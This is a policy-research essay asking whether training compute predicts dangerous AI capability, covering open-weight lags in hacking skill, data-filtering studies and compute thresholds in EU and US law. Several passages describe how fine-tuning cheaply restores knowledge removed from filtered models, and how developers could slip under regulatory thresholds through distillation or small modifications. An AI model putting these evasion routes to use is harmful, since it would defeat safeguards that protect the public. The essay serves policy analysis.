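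Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Z.ai is one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory.

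AISI's researchers warn that this lag may not hold for the larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis also sees the gap moving in cycles, in which one leading company jumps ahead and others then work out how, partly through distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

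Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 how long frontier ability takes to reach a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. It compared the trend in the best scores at the frontier with the trend among models that fit on such a card, which it calculated could hold about 40 billion parameters at reduced precision. The lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and 12 months in votes by people comparing answers. In January 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in independent tests, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had scored four months earlier.

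These are the published estimates side by side:

| Followers | Lag behind the frontier | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models for one gaming card, 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

Besides distillation, these lags are short because followers copy published methods and buy more chips. Small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, so the real delay may be longer. Still, after a first crossing, defenders should plan for a lag of months, and the lags between past models are a better basis for that plan than the price of compute.

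### Harm from models that never approach a threshold

Some harms need so little compute that no training threshold would catch them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Using the scores of more than 5,000 open models, it found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Training compute did not necessarily fall as much, because developers now train small models on far more text.

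Puri then took real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, including a Brexit botnet that had posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages. Puri broke each case into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate, and measured the compute for each piece. A cluster of ten old data-centre chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, could handle the upper compute estimate for every campaign. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for such campaigns, but there is evidence for parts of them. In one experiment that Puri cites, a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

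These crimes are less severe than the attacks that compute triggers are mainly meant to anticipate. Larger models could already help with them years ago, so there is no first crossing left to predict. But they matter for the other use of compute, which is choosing which models to test. A 10^25 FLOP filter misses small models that can do this kind of harm, and it would also miss a small model distilled from a much more dangerous one.

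Lowering the threshold to include them would also cover ordinary work. Puri found that common commercial and scientific jobs, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, used more compute than any of the criminal campaigns. A regulator could instead require tests for any model trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold, whatever the student's own FLOP count. That rule would work for companies that disclose their teachers, but a company that had collected its training data through thousands of fraudulent accounts would have a strong reason not to disclose its teacher.

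## Whether compute or training data decides specific hazardous knowledge

Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, but not what data the model was trained on. If two developers use the same FLOP on nearly the same text, but one first removes everything about dangerous biology, their models might do equally well on every ordinary test and still differ in the field a regulator cares about most. Researchers have recently built such pairs of models, mainly to find out whether removing text makes models safer. Their results also show how much hazardous knowledge can differ between models trained with the same compute.

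### Matched models with and without hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens with about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on data filtered to remove documents that might teach dangerous biology. A strict filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,200, which removed roughly 8% of the documents. A looser filter passed those documents to a small classifier, which restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the token count equal. Even the most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

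The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

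| Training text | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, looser in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the strict filter lowered the model's score from 11 points above guessing to slightly below it. With the options shown, the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by about two-fifths. General scores changed by less than two points. Anyone who knew only the compute and the general scores would have judged these models equally dangerous.

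In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at Anthropic from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over guessing. General knowledge, code and prose did not get significantly worse.

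They also found it hard to predict what a filter would do. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents that the team had generated for testing. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the generated ones. So even developers who know exactly what they removed have to test the finished model to learn what it knows.

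### Whether the gap lasts

So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in knowledge of the removed subject has widened with model size, although a larger model might be expected to learn more from what the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens about medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. If that ratio held at 10^26 FLOP, a filtered model would know as much about the subject as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a long extrapolation, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite another study in which the gap also widened with size,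 in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Anyone who can download a filtered model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. Their filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models that had received safety measures only after pretraining. Even so, it used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original run, too little for a compute trigger to register. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such attempt at about $50.

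Good data may be harder to get than compute. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. For an attacker without that material, filtering would be a bigger obstacle than the $50 suggests.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge before pretraining. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about such steps. An outside forecaster who can estimate a model's training compute therefore often has no information about its data.

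### Biological models far below the general thresholds

Filtering makes a general model less dangerous than one would predict from its training compute. Specialised biological models, which train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, can be more dangerous than their compute suggests. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology and found that reported training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's and New York's. Epoch concluded that the field seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

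Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks most of these tools pose little risk, but worries that a few could help skilled people do things no expert can do today. Chatbots, by contrast, mostly help novices with what experts already know.

The 2023 executive order therefore set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, 10^23 FLOP, which is the one Hooker examined and a thousandth of the order's general threshold. The general threshold would have missed all of these models, even the largest, xTrimoPGLM. A witness in Canada's Parliament gave a related reason, that such models need less compute to learn something dangerous (openparliament.ca). The order also commissioned a study of the biosecurity risks of generative models trained on biological data (Federal Register, 2023).

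Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists over a dozen models within a factor of ten of the lower threshold and reports that training compute for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that pace, many more would soon have crossed the threshold. But the largest training run in Epoch's later survey used only about 10^24 operations, less than twice what xTrimoPGLM used in 2023. That fits the idea that data, not compute, limits these models.

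Whether a model crossed the threshold also depended more on its design than on how dangerous it was. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as more specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The specialised tools could stay under the threshold however useful they became. The exemption for models trained mostly on other data was also large. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data and still be exempt. Halstead expects compute to predict risk less reliably for biological tools than for language models, because the tools vary so much. He suggests that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities, but this would give warning only after researchers had built and described a tool.

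### Removing and restoring biological data

Developers of some open biological models, including the genome model Evo 2, have left certain viral data out of training as a precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore some, but not all, of the missing ability, and that the filtered model already held some relevant information. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning also improved some of Evo 2's abilities. Neither team had an otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so they could not say exactly how much filtering had reduced its abilities.

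Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, and the largest used about 375 times as much compute as the smallest. The strictest filter removed about 5% of the sequences. On one prediction task, the largest unfiltered model did much better on viral proteins than the smallest. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins over the same range of sizes, but 99% as much on other proteins. A trend fitted to overall performance would have badly overestimated how much the extra compute improved the filtered models on viral proteins.

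Restoring the ability in the largest model took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half a percent of its pretraining compute, and under $80 of chip time. The compute required rose with model size, and the team thinks it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. They measured ability with viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm, which no current benchmark for these models captures. Still, once a filtered biological model is public, its training compute is a very poor guide to what it will be able to do, which depends much more on who has the missing data.

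### How well a general score predicts one field

Kaplan would watch a model's overall capability score as well as its pretraining loss. But a single score also has to predict performance in particular fields. Ho and colleagues found that their general score explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. An R² of 0.71 means that the typical error is still about 54% as large as it would be from guessing the benchmark's average score for every model. At 0.81 it is about 44%. The test was also generous, since the same benchmark results had gone into the general score.

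The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which relies on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind its models more for images. Such errors are useful to a forecaster, because a company that has favoured code in one model will probably favour it in the next. Errors caused by a secret filter or a secret collection of biological data don't help a forecaster in this way.

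### Facts and skills

When other researchers removed toxic or harmful content from training text, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering failed there because a model needs no precise information to be rude or to agree to a bad request, so it can pick up such tendencies from almost any text. They explain that filtering works on scientific facts because these are precise and appear in a small share of documents, which a developer can remove while leaving the rest.

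Planning and coding skills are harder to remove than specific hazardous knowledge. Almost any text with an argument or a procedure can teach some planning, and reinforcement learning trains both skills directly. A developer could remove all code from the training data, but the product would lose much of its value. Removing only the dangerous part would also be difficult, because fixing a security flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it. That is why gains in hacking ability, such as the jump in Claude Mythos Preview, tend to come with better general coding.

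Some evidence from Ho and colleagues supports the link between skills and general ability. Their general score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of software tasks that models can complete. The 18 individual benchmarks they could test this way explained a median of 62%. SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, predicted task length worse than using no benchmark score. So a model's ability to complete long software tasks seems to follow its overall ability more closely than its score on that coding test, although the comparison covers few models.

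Some dangerous tasks require both planning ability and specific knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project depends on 20 facts and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If the model has an independent 99% chance of knowing each fact, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time. If a filter on the training data cuts that chance to 90%, it gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time. This moderate loss of knowledge makes the project much less likely to succeed, even though the model plans as well as before. Training compute can help forecast how well a model plans, but judging whether it knows the facts requires seeing the training data or testing the model.

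### Looking up or working out what is missing

One objection is that a capable model doesn't need to remember a fact it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this by writing 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and giving models each question with its summary. The models trained on filtered data did well because they could use the summaries. An additional safety measure made the models worse at using such text, but no defence worked when the team both supplied the text and fine-tuned the models.

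O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a person can find a document with a search tool, because that person can also read it without the model's help. This is fair when a single paper contains the answer. It is less convincing for an agent that can read thousands of papers and combine what it finds, which better general ability makes possible.

A strong model might also derive some missing facts from principles that the filter left in the training data, but it can't derive the outcome of an experiment that theory doesn't predict. The matched language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and no reasoning training, so their results don't show how much a frontier model could derive. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is evidence that growth alone doesn't replace the missing knowledge, at least at that scale.

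How much a forecaster should discount a filtered model's compute therefore depends on how people will use the model. If the company runs it on its own servers without web access, the missing data may keep its hazardous knowledge well below what its compute suggests. If the model can search the web, or anyone can download it, it is safer to assume that it can get any publicly available knowledge, and general ability is again the better guide. Neither assumption helps with a small biological model trained on data that only its developer holds, because its compute would be below every current threshold and outsiders would have no general capability score to judge it by.

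## Whether each new model is a small enough step

Errors in predicting ability from compute would matter less if every new model were only slightly stronger than the one before. A developer could test its current model, find it well short of danger, and expect the next one to do the same things a little better. METR (2026) relied partly on this reasoning when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to show the limits of its ability. METR still judged Mythos 5 a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. The results and a little extra evidence from Anthropic were consistent with the trend among earlier models.

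Others accept that the steps may be small but aren't reassured. If the danger threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, as Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's loss chart implies, it could lie just above the current model, where even a small step would cross it. The two sides disagree about how likely each step is to cross the threshold and whether anyone would notice in time.

### The chance that a step crosses

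Suppose a dangerous capability appears somewhere in the next six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and every point in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that the developer moves up in fourfold steps, the increase that Anthropic has used as a signal to retest its models. One step covers log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the first step has a 0.6 / 6 = 10% chance of crossing the threshold. After five uneventful steps, three orders of magnitude remain and the next step has a 20% chance. In general, if the range is R orders of magnitude, each step is s and n steps have passed without incident, the chance for the next step is

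P = s / (R − n × s)

| Range (orders of magnitude) | First step | After two uneventful steps | After five uneventful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 6 | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 4 | 15% | 22% | 61% |
| 2 | 30% | 76% | Already crossed |

If forecasters could narrow the range of training compute where the threshold might lie to two orders of magnitude, their forecast would be alarming but useful, because the developer would know that the next two or three models needed exceptional care. When the range spans twelve orders of magnitude, no single step looks dangerous, so the developer never has an obvious point at which to stop, even though the threshold is just as certain to be reached.

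The rise from 10% to 20% depends on the range having a known upper end. If every step carried the same 10% risk, five quiet steps would not change the risk of the next one. Someone who doesn't know the risk per step could take a little comfort from the quiet steps. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for an event that has not yet happened, gives the next step a chance of one in seven after five quiet steps and one in 52 after fifty. But the rule assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

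There may also be more than one threshold. If there are five, each independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the six orders of magnitude, the first step has a 41% chance of crossing at least one.

Splitting a given increase in compute into smaller steps doesn't change the total chance of reaching the threshold. Three fourfold steps and a single 64-fold step both cover 1.8 orders of magnitude, with the same 30% chance in total of reaching it. But with smaller steps, the first model to cross the threshold tends to overshoot it by less. The average overshoot is a factor of two for a fourfold step and a factor of eight for a 64-fold step. If the first dangerous model is only slightly dangerous, the developer has a chance to notice the problem and add safeguards, provided that its tests are good enough and it runs them before the next step.

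A developer also learns less from a small step about how quickly its models are improving. By the conversion used earlier, in which a gain of P points on the Epoch index equals exp(P / 4.2) times the compute, a fourfold step adds about six points. Epoch's 90% intervals are three to five points wide for each model, so a true gain of six could easily be measured as three or nine. The developer would need several steps to estimate the rate of improvement, and any of them might reach the dangerous capability.

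The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how large its step was. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by 1× to 50× a year. If a company uses four times as much raw compute as it did a year ago, its effective compute has grown 4× to 200×, and the chance of crossing is between 10% and 38%. A company that tested only after what it believed was a fourfold increase could have taken nearly four such steps.

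### How large the steps have been

OpenAI used to take much larger steps. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks GPT-4 was similar, so GPT-4 probably used between 30 and 130 times as much compute as GPT-3. This fits the notes in *GPT 4.5*, where OpenAI staff say that each whole number in a GPT model's name stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. A half-number step would then be about tenfold, which would put GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

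Later steps in raw compute have been smaller, and one went backwards. The last column below converts each increase into fourfold steps.

| Step | Increase in training compute | Fourfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 30× to 130× | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | About 10× | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Probably a decrease | Below 0 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | None (3.6 and 3.4 × 10^25) | 0 |
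| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 2× to 4.4× | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5 | About 4× | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's next, larger model | About 5× | 1.2 |

The figures in the Claude rows are rough. Epoch AI calls its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 speculative, and Nesov's revised guess is half that. The last two rows use only Nesov's guesses. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the model after GPT-5 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If it did, and if Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, that model used at least three times as much compute as GPT-5.

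GPT-5's capability gain over GPT-4.5 was equivalent to 2.4 fourfold increases in training compute, so someone tracking only compute would have missed one of the larger steps of the decade.

Anthropic's recent releases are closer together. On the company's own index, Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each gained nearly five points on the previous version, equivalent to about three times the compute, a little less than a fourfold step. The strongest internal model of November 2026 gained another 6.9 points, equivalent to about five times the compute. These steps are small enough to satisfy the first side of the argument, but they come quickly. From Fable 5 in June to the internal model in November, the gains were equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, or 28% of the hypothetical six orders of magnitude in five months. Testers had roughly two months with each model before the next one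 arrived.

OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from GPT-5.5 to that model was about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, but it took months instead of more than two years.

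### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best estimate of the size of this jump. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, using a version of the method behind the general index, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

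The jump is clear in exploit development, the work of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete a long attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 17%. Mythos Preview also completed an entire attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

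It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

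Before 2026, more training compute and better methods together raised effective compute about 25-fold a year, so seven months corresponds to about a 6.5-fold increase, or 1.4 fourfold steps. The ends of the interval correspond to 2.2-fold and 33-fold increases.

Training compute would have given part of the warning. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the Opus models before it used less than 10^26. A threefold increase equals about four months of ordinary progress, which could account for more than half of the surprise. Mowshowitz similarly thought, in *Claude Mythos #3*, that the model fit the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. Anyone who knew about the larger run could have prepared for a stronger model, but couldn't have known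 from the FLOP count that it would be so good at hacking.

The difference between two versions of the model is harder to explain by compute. Epoch AI had scores for an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. If the improvement came from post-training, a count of pretraining compute would not have shown it.

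Loss would have been no more useful for GPT-5.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a model from more than a year earlier. It might have helped with Mythos. Anthropic's loss had fallen from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 by Fable 5, so people inside the company could see that its base models had improved. But Anthropic didn't publish the curve until December 2026, and there was no record linking a particular loss to hacking ability.

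Tests of earlier models gave the best warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Extending Epoch AI's trend line in early April would have predicted Mythos's level of ability around November. That forecast would have been right about the ability but about seven months late, which supports the view that each model provides evidence about the next. The error was still serious for hospitals or utilities that needed those months to patch their systems.

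Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. The gap became visible only on harder benchmarks released later, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. METR had the same problem measuring Mythos 5 in June. A policy of small steps therefore needs tests that are hard enough for the next model and are written before that model exists.

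The two evaluations also show that tracking a general trend can miss a particular danger. METR found Mythos 5 roughly on trend on a test set of mostly software and research tasks, but Epoch AI considers it modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which was already seven months ahead of trend.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A small step in compute could produce a large change in behaviour if abilities appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). In tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned the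 same year as Wei that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps were a "mirage" that came from the way researchers scored the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can leap while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Suppose a model attempts AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps, and succeeds at each step independently. If its success rate per step is 90%, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 97% it completes 38% of attacks, and at 99% it completes 73%. The underlying skill improves gradually, and a tester who measured each step would see the change coming. But harm depends on completed attacks, which would go from rare to common within a few small improvements.

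In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found that better scoring does not always restore predictability. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a test of school science, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of all possible text, rose reliably with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the wrong ones on offer, the share fell to about 40%, because the score then also depends on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers, which goes up and down as models grow. Accuracy followed compute less closely still. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, did little to make performance more predictable.

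Later studies suggest that some jumps are real. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which sharp improvements remained under continuous measures, and others in which models stayed at chance on a hard task until their pretraining loss fell below a critical value. It also describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text in its prompt after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in miniature models. However, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts an argument that the apparent emergence comes from training to follow instructions combined with a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt.

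Researchers can locate a critical loss only after a model has passed it. Before then, testing the parts of a dangerous task separately is a more useful precaution, because the parts may improve steadily for some time before a model can combine them.

### Steps without a natural unit

The calculation of the chance of crossing the threshold assumed that the threshold was equally likely to be at any point on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. There is no strong reason to prefer that scale, and a different scale gives a different chance for the same step. Lewis's objection that measures of capability lack units of constant size therefore applies here with some force.

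Whether a new model looks like a small step depends on the unit of measurement. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 293 minutes, and that Opus 4.6 had the same chance on tasks of about 719 minutes. The gain in minutes was larger than all earlier progress on this measure combined, but it was 1.3 doublings, which is an ordinary step.

The next table keeps the fourfold steps and the six orders of magnitude, and changes only the scale on which the threshold is equally likely to be at any point. It assumes that with each tenfold increase in compute, a model can complete tasks four times as long, as Ho and colleagues' formula implies, and that loss falls at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020.

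| Scale on which every point is equally likely | Chance that the first step crosses | Chance that the last step crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (logarithmic) | 10% | 10% |
| Pretraining loss | 13% | 7% |
| Task length in hours | 0.03% | 57% |

Two people could agree on every fact about existing models and still have estimates for the next one that differ by a factor of 400. One would want to stop now, while the other would see almost no risk until the end of the range. More precise measurements of compute would not resolve the disagreement. Direct tests are more useful, because whether a model can complete a particular attack does not depend on the units used to measure capability. However, these tests cannot forecast what future models will be able to do.

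### Danger that grows with the size of the step

Some recent economic models avoid a single threshold and let danger build up as capability grows. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates two kinds. A model already in use poses a state hazard, which depends on how capable it is and builds up with every month of use. Training a more capable model poses a step hazard, because nobody yet knows how that model will behave, and this hazard grows with the amount of capability gained. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the chance of catastrophe per month as

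λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, on a scale from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The function h gives the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

Added up over time, the formula's second term, the step hazard, does not depend on speed, because a developer that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level. It depends only on the distance covered and on how much safety knowledge the developer had along the way. Ten small steps are therefore as dangerous as one large step of the same total size unless the developer learns more about safety between them. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual share of compute cuts the danger of any later step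 to 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly without that research increases the total hazard, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged.

In the scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the two hazards contribute equally. Step hazard alone would then give a 50% chance. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a company at full speed crosses in the last three of 18 months. A step that looked acceptable in the first half would be about three times as dangerous, on average, if the same company took it in the second half.

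These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan presents them as an illustration. The model covers a loss of human control over AI, not misuse such as someone using Mythos to attack a power grid. The problem of units also remains. A different scale for F would leave the total danger unchanged if k changed to match, but nobody has measured k on any scale. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, concentrates on another unknown, how much protection a month of safety research provides. A short delay between steps removes much of the danger if research is productive, but the same protection could take years if it is weak. The case for small steps depends on how productive the research is, because the steps themselves offer no protection in this model.

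## How compute triggers have performed as alarms

Several governments and AI companies have set duties that apply once a model's training compute passes a threshold. By the end of 2026, there were enough models above and below these thresholds to check how well they worked. A good trigger covers the models that turn out to matter and few others, and it goes off early enough for someone to act.

### What the laws count and require

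The EU has the lowest compute threshold in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it, so the notice can arrive before training starts. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines keep the Act's broad way of counting compute, which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model is above the EU threshold and the company can't find out or estimate the model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

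The one-third limit is high, given how much capability a small amount of post-training can add. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute to turn it into o1, raising accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth of the base model's compute. An outside company that made either improvement to an open model would have stayed under the limit.

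The US executive order of October 2023 required anyone training, or planning to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the order counted compute for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the EU counts. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2.5 × 10^24 for generating training text, the total is above 10^25 by the EU's method and below it by the order's. Epoch AI adds that neither method includes the compute for training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

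California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as New York's RAISE Act. The California total includes computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their test results.

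In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining a lower threshold with a test of company size. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capability. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, so small companies would be exempt mainly because of the size test.

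David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. In October, after a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft put the June proposal into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). If Congress kept the size test, a startup would be exempt until its AI revenue or research budget became very large.

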